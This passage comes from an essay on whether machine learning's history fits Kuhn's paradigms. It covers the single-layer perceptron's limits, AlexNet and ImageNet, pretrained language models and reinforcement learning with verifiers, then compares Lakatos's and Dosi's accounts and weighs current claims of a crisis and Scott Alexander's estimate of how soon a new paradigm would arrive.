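By 2012, researchers had already rejected neural networks once. Around 1970 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that the simplest kind, the single-layer perceptron, could not solve some problems that look easy, such as telling whether a picture contains one connected shape or several.

The smallest example is a unit that should switch on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. The unit adds up the weights of its active inputs and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold *t*. It must stay off when both inputs are off, so *t* can't be negative. Each weight must exceed *t* by itself, so the two weights together exceed 2*t*, which is at least *t*. The unit therefore also switches on when both inputs are on, which is wrong. Networks with more layers can solve the problem, but people found them difficult to train.

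The pattern recognition blog 37steps recounts that for almost 25 years, anyone who presented work on such networks had to say whether they had read Minsky and Papert. Kuhn thought a community needs a replacement before it abandons a paradigm, and engineers already had one because they could train other kinds of classifier. According to 37steps, they were glad of a reason to avoid a complicated subject.

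Neural networks later came back into use, but mainstream researchers still expected little from deep ones, which they considered impractical to compute and theoretically inelegant (*Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, 2025). AlexNet's win was therefore an anomaly for them. But AlexNet was also the replacement for the old approach, so there was no period in which researchers knew that approach was failing and had nothing better. The best ImageNet error with hand-designed features had fallen the year before, which looked like ordinary progress. Graphics chips, which companies had developed for video games, were part of the cause, and Kuhn's account allows for causes from outside the field.

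The exemplar needs more explanation than the anomaly. Dotan and Milli ask why this contest mattered when Jürgen Schmidhuber's team had already won four computer vision competitions with deep networks between May 2011 and September 2012. They think the dataset's size was an important reason. The established contest, PASCAL VOC, had 20 categories and 19,737 images in 2010. ImageNet had 1,000 categories and 1,461,406 images, about 74 times as many, yet for its first two years it ran as a "taster" beside PASCAL. Jia Deng, who led the paper introducing the database, remembered people asking why anyone would try to recognise thousands of objects before they could recognise one well. Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's inventors, recalled thinking a really good result on ImageNet would mean solving image recognition.

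The community then reorganised. In 2013 Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others founded a conference for deep learning, the International Conference on Learning Representations. The Gradient's *Limitations of Deep Learning for Vision, and How We Might Fix Them* complained that researchers found it hard to publish anything unrelated to neural networks and that courses often ignored older techniques. The change in courses is good evidence of a shift, since students learn a paradigm through its solved problems.

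Even so, Kriegler (2022) concluded in *Paradigmatic Revolutions in Computer Vision* that current deep learning methods cannot fully constitute a paradigm for computer vision. Kriegler described the advances as driven by technology and researchers as eager to accept the new models. Explanation may be missing. In the essay *Deep Learning*, a computer vision teacher complained that researchers adjust an architecture, tune its settings and record a benchmark score, but few analyse why the adjustment worked. The teacher asked why the field had "abandoned good old fashioned science". Deep learning gave vision researchers model solutions and a way to judge them, but not a theory of what seeing is, so it fits Kuhn's narrow sense of a paradigm better than his broad one.

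### One model for many tasks

Before pretrained models, a hospital that wanted to predict pneumonia trained a model on its own patients, and the model might not work at another hospital nearby. Dhar uses this example to argue that pretraining turned artificial intelligence from a set of separate applications into a general-purpose technology.

Developers trained language models to predict the next word and found that the models could also explain jokes and summarise legal documents. Dhar cites a conjecture by the language researcher Samuel Bowman that predicting text happens to be hard enough to force a model to learn a lot about the world. These abilities would have surprised a researcher who believed that every skill needed its own labelled examples, much as X-rays surprised physicists. But single-task models had not run into any general failure. Researchers moved to pretrained models because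 they were better and more convenient.

Once they had moved, they treated the new models' failures as puzzles. In 2023 Dhar reported that ChatGPT could not tell what "it" meant in a sentence about a trophy that would not fit into a suitcase because "it" was too small. Later models handle such sentences easily, and their developers did not need a new paradigm to fix the problem.

Incommensurability appears when researchers try to agree on a fair comparison. Suppose a translation program has trained on a million pairs of sentences, while GPT-3 is given only three in its prompt. GPT-3 breaks a rule that both must use the same training data, because OpenAI had already trained it on about 300 billion tokens, but it wins if the test is how few examples a user has to supply. Supporters of each program can calculate both scores and still reject the other side's test as unfair. They disagree about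 what counts as training data, so the case bears directly on the dispute over data and technique.

### A smaller revolution

The move to reinforcement learning with verifiers is the weakest candidate. It does have an exemplar in DeepSeek-R1, whose published recipe showed other laboratories how to pose problems and mark the answers. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the news site Transformer, credits this kind of training with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use. But it adds that models still get most of their knowledge from pretraining on human text, and that reinforcement learning refines how they reason with it. The old paradigm therefore survives as the first stage of the new recipe. DeepSeek also reported its results on contests and benchmarks already used to test earlier models.

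The change may have been larger for reinforcement learning researchers than for language model developers. If Shunyu Yao is right that an agent's prior knowledge matters more than its algorithm, the researchers had to give up a long-held assumption, while most of the developers only added a stage to model training. Kuhn saw the same kind of difference between physicists and astronomers after the discovery of X-rays.

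### One paradigm or many

The count of revolutions also depends on how much a paradigm includes. Pelillo and Scantamburlo (2016), in *Philosophy Meets Machine Learning*, asked whether the field was mature in Kuhn's sense, meaning that it had acquired a paradigm. Such maturity has little to do with careful experiments. Scantamburlo points out that Aristotle's physics was as mature as today's by this standard. The growing collection of test datasets and statistical checks therefore doesn't show whether the field is mature.

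Pelillo and Scantamburlo found a series of paradigms in the narrow sense of the word, including neural networks, support vector machines, random forests and deep learning, but only one in the broad sense. They call it essentialism, the assumption that the world consists of separate objects whose fixed properties determine their classes. Researchers who make this assumption describe every object as a list of numbers, called features, and tend to overlook its surroundings and its relations to other objects. Pelillo and Scantamburlo saw signs of a move towards methods that start from relations or similarities between objects.

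By their broad measure, the change of 2012 was not a revolution. A deep image classifier learns the features that people used to design, but it still turns each picture into a list of numbers and assigns it to a class. The transformer, which Google researchers published the year after the tutorial, is a harder case. Attention calculates a word's numbers partly from the other words around it, so the same word gets different numbers in different sentences. One could call this the relational approach that Pelillo and Scantamburlo hoped for, or say that each word is still represented by a list of numbers. The paradigm is so broad that it is difficult to say what would count as leaving it.

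### The objection from shared scores

All these comparisons with Kuhn face the objection that machine learning has better and worse tools but no revolutions. 37steps calls pattern recognition "mainly an engineering field", and engineers can compare rival designs directly. In 2012, for example, AlexNet clearly beat its rivals on the same test images. Priestley and Lavoisier could not settle their argument with a single measurement, because they disagreed about what they had in the jar.

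Scantamburlo rejects the sharp line between engineering and science because neural networks have served both. Early researchers built them to study and imitate the brain. When the networks came back into fashion, people valued them for reading postal codes and producing speech, and no longer claimed that they resembled a brain. This history is a reason to apply Kuhn to the field, but it doesn't answer the point about scores.

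Dotan and Milli answer that point by keeping only one part of incommensurability, the disagreement about which problems and standards matter. They find differences in what words mean, or in how people perceive the world, much less convincing in machine learning than in physics, because machine learning researchers are not mainly proposing theories about the world. They argue that commitment to one type of model affects which problems researchers choose, where they look for solutions, and what tools and datasets they build.

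ImageNet illustrates the disagreement over standards. A hospital with records of 500 patients has good reason to ask which method works best with 500 examples, and the answer might be support vector machines. A supporter of deep learning could call that test unfair because it has too little data, while a supporter of the older method could object that ImageNet has unrealistically plentiful data. Dotan and Milli add that the choice of test has social consequences, because tests with abundant data and compute favour organisations that can afford both, use more energy, and encourage the collection of personal information. They cite OpenAI's finding that the compute behind leading results doubled about every two years before 2012 and about every three and a half months afterwards. They take this as a sign that researchers had changed their idea of how to make progress, although cheaper access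 to chips must also have contributed.

Test images can also favour one side. In *Why Does Data-Driven Beat Theory-Driven Computer Vision?*, Tsotsos and colleagues found a strong mismatch between the camera settings in common vision datasets and those at which older, theory-driven algorithms work best. They argue that deep learning's methods would not have made it so dominant without a change in how vision researchers ran experiments.

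By 2014, networks pretrained on ImageNet were also beating older methods on PASCAL, the benchmark the older community had preferred, so deep learning did not win only because researchers changed the test. But these networks had trained on about a million images from outside PASCAL, so a critic could still object that the comparison was unfair. Shared benchmarks make rival methods easier to compare than Priestley's and Lavoisier's theories were, and the remaining disagreement is mostly about how much data and compute a method may use.

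Better scores also can't show what kind of change produced them. In *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years*, Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues (2026) suspect that benchmark curves cannot show whether the recent acceleration is a change in kind or a change in budget.

### Accounts with other requirements

Kuhn's account is one of several, and some of the others suit engineering better. They also give datasets different roles.

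In 1970, the philosopher Imre Lakatos replaced paradigms with research programmes. As Dotan and Milli explain, supporters of a programme defend its core hypotheses and, when a prediction fails, adjust the auxiliary hypotheses that connect the core to observations. A Newtonian whose prediction is wrong can blame the telescope, and a deep learning researcher whose network fails can blame a shortage of data or compute. Lakatos thought such adjustments were sometimes acceptable. He called a programme progressive if its adjustments led to new predictions that turned out to be right, and degenerating if they only explained away failures.

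Lakatos's account fits neural networks well. For decades their supporters could explain poor results by saying that the networks needed more examples. ImageNet supplied the examples, and the networks' success on it bore out that claim. In Lakatos's scheme, a dataset can therefore test whether a programme is progressing. He also allowed rival programmes to exist side by side and a neglected one to recover, which describes the history of neural networks better than a sequence of single paradigms does. However, he gave no rule for how long to wait for a programme to succeed, so supporters of today's programme can still answer critics by saying that it needs more data.

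The economist Giovanni Dosi adapted Kuhn's idea to industry in a 1982 article, *Technological Paradigms and Technological Trajectories*. He defined a technological paradigm as a pattern for solving selected technical problems using selected scientific principles and materials. A trajectory is the ordinary progress engineers make within that pattern, usually by improving trade-offs such as performance against cost. The pattern also leads them to overlook other possibilities. Economic and institutional pressures help determine which paradigm prevails. In semiconductors, American military and space programmes helped set the direction as early customers.

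Dosi's account requires no crisis, and it avoids the objection about shared scores because buyers can compare old and new products on price and performance. The growth of transformers looks like a trajectory in Dosi's sense, with the scaling laws describing its trade-offs. Verifiers probably belong to the same trajectory, since they add a stage without replacing the architecture or the pretraining. Datasets are among the trajectory's materials. A larger or cleaner dataset would normally move a laboratory further along the same trajectory, while a data source that required different principles, such as an agent's own experience, might start a new one.

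The historian Peter Galison studied the detectors of particle physics in *Image and Logic* (1997). Some physicists photographed individual events in cloud and bubble chambers, while others collected statistics with electronic counters. Galison argued that theory, experiment and instruments each have their own history, and that breaks in one often don't coincide with breaks in the others. Machine learning's ingredients also have separate histories. The ImageNet database appeared in 2009, AlexNet in 2012 and the transformer in 2017, while graphics chips developed largely independently of all three. Galison also described "trading zones", in which groups with different assumptions cooperate through a limited common language. A benchmark can make this possible, as when linguists and statisticians could enter the same speech contest without agreeing on what speech was.

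In *Imagined Worlds* (1997), the physicist Freeman Dyson drew a simpler distinction between revolutions driven by concepts, which explain old things in new ways, and revolutions driven by tools, which find new things that need explaining. He thought the second kind was much more common. His distinction separates the first change, which replaced a theory of intelligence, from the later three, which came mostly from tools. But tools include sources of data, such as the telescope, as well as graphics chips and optimisers, so the distinction can't divide the credit among data, technique and compute.

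### Is a dataset an instrument, an anomaly or an exemplar?

All three descriptions fit some datasets. Common Crawl works like an instrument because it gives researchers a large amount of text without determining how they use it. A benchmark that good models fail may contain an anomaly if the existing approach led researchers to expect success. A low score on a new, deliberately hard test is only an unsolved puzzle.

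A dataset can't be an exemplar without a solution. In 2010, ImageNet was a problem that nobody had solved impressively, and it became part of an exemplar when AlexNet did. This fits Cristianini's emphasis on success stories. If the exemplar defines a paradigm, neither the dataset nor the technique could have created the paradigm of 2012 by itself.

Dhar's summary of the four paradigms shows the same division. One column gives each paradigm a new source of knowledge: human experts, then databases, then images and sound, then almost everything. A supporter of the data view could read this column as the history of the field, but the column of exemplars lists rules, networks, deep networks and pretrained deep networks, which are techniques except for the word "pretrained". Dhar also says the need for data curation fell from high to minimal, which overstates the change. The experiments with filtered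 web text show that developers of pretrained models gained a great deal by choosing pages carefully. They stopped labelling individual examples and started selecting among billions of them.

### Claims of a crisis now

Some prominent researchers think the field has reached another turning point. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), Sutskever called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, give or take a few years, and expected another age of research from 2026. He wanted models that learn as efficiently as people do. He later clarified that scaling would keep producing improvements, but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025).

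Investors have put large sums into alternatives, as Transformer reports.

| Company | What it bets on | Money raised |
|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs, which LeCun launched after leaving Meta | Models that learn how the world works from sight and sound, and predict in an abstract form without reproducing every pixel or word | More than $1 billion |
| World Labs, founded by Fei-Fei Li, who led the ImageNet project | Models that generate and simulate physical environments | $1 billion, at a reported valuation of $5 billion |
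| Ineffable Intelligence, founded by David Silver | Reinforcement learning from experience, without imitating human data | More than $1 billion |
| Odyssey | Models that simulate environments | $310 million, at a valuation of $1.45 billion |
| Unreasonable Labs | Language models combined with explicit symbolic reasoning | $13.5 million |

These companies disagree about which part of the current approach is at fault. Silver wants to replace the training data, LeCun wants richer data and a different objective and architecture, and Yuan Cao of Unreasonable Labs wants to bring back part of the approach that statistical methods replaced. Kuhn lists competing proposals and open discontent among the symptoms of a crisis.

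But Kuhn's scientists multiplied theories because they could not make the old one work. Transformer's article finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. Venture capital also lets people pursue alternatives long before a crisis, since investors can profit from a small chance of a very large success. Alexandre LeBrun, the chief executive of AMI Labs, predicted that within six months every company would call itself a world model to raise money.

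The best candidate for an anomaly is the amount of experience AI systems need. *Transformer*'s writer qualified for a Florida driving test after 50 supervised hours, while Waymo's driving system had covered more than 200 million miles on roads and billions more in simulation. But researchers have long known that neural networks need many examples, and the scaling laws make this requirement explicit. A result that a paradigm predicts is not an anomaly, even if people dislike it. The need for so much experience could become an anomaly if more data and compute stopped bringing the expected gains.

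Evidence about what models learn internally is mixed. Researchers trained a small GPT on lists of moves from the board game Othello and found that its internal activity represented the board, which it had never seen. Another group trained transformers to give almost flawless driving directions in New York and found an internal map full of impossible routes. Supporters of world models can cite the New York experiment as a sign that text prediction leaves out something basic, and their opponents can cite the Othello experiment.

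Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, estimated about a 50 percent chance that general intelligence needs one or two more big ideas. His estimate is as much about how much normal science remains as about a revolution, because Kuhn's puzzle-solvers also needed good ideas.

### How long a new paradigm would take

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten in May 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander argued that general AI need not be far away even if language models need a new paradigm. He estimated the wait with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long as it already has. Transformers and language models had arrived nine years earlier, so he expected an equally important advance in about nine more years. For an advance as large as deep learning, which he dated to 2010, he estimated sixteen.

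The rule also gives the odds of a shorter wait. If *a* years have passed since the last advance, the chance that the next one arrives within *x* more years is *x* / (*a* + *x*). With *a* = 9 and *x* = 3, the chance is 3/12, or 25 percent. For deep learning, with *a* = 16, the chance reaches 25 percent after a little over five years. Alexander concluded that people who expect a new paradigm should still take seriously the possibility of general AI within about five years.

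The same formula gives a 25 percent chance of waiting more than 27 years for another advance like the transformer, and the same chance of waiting more than 48 years for one like deep learning. Alexander thought the true waits would be shorter, because there are far more researchers than before and AI systems will increasingly help them. However, his list of landmarks has a 43-year gap between the multi-layer perceptron in 1967 and modern deep learning in 2010. Someone applying the rule in 1977 would have expected to wait ten more years, but the actual wait was 33. The list also depends on which advances one considers landmarks, so the rule gives a rough range at best.

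He also argued that a new paradigm would start from wherever language models had stopped. In the past, he wrote, new paradigms let scaling continue after the old one stopped turning scale into results efficiently. The transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT mostly because companies had to scale it up, and they now have the chips. If language models stalled, laboratories would try the proposals they already had, find one that worked, and carry on.

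Alexander describes something much closer to Dosi's trajectory than to a Kuhnian revolution. He assumes that the old and new approaches pursue the same goal and that researchers can continue the old curve with the new method. In a Kuhnian revolution, researchers might have to give up some solved problems and learn to value others, and they could not simply continue the old curve.

His argument also relies on compute carrying over to a new paradigm, but some of the proposed paradigms would need data that language model developers don't have. Oliver Cameron of Odyssey described today's world models as roughly equivalent to GPT-2, and the first-person videos of everyday tasks that would improve them are much scarcer than text. Startups are paying people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry with cameras on their foreheads. A laboratory that switched to world models could use its existing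 chips immediately, but it would still have to collect the videos.
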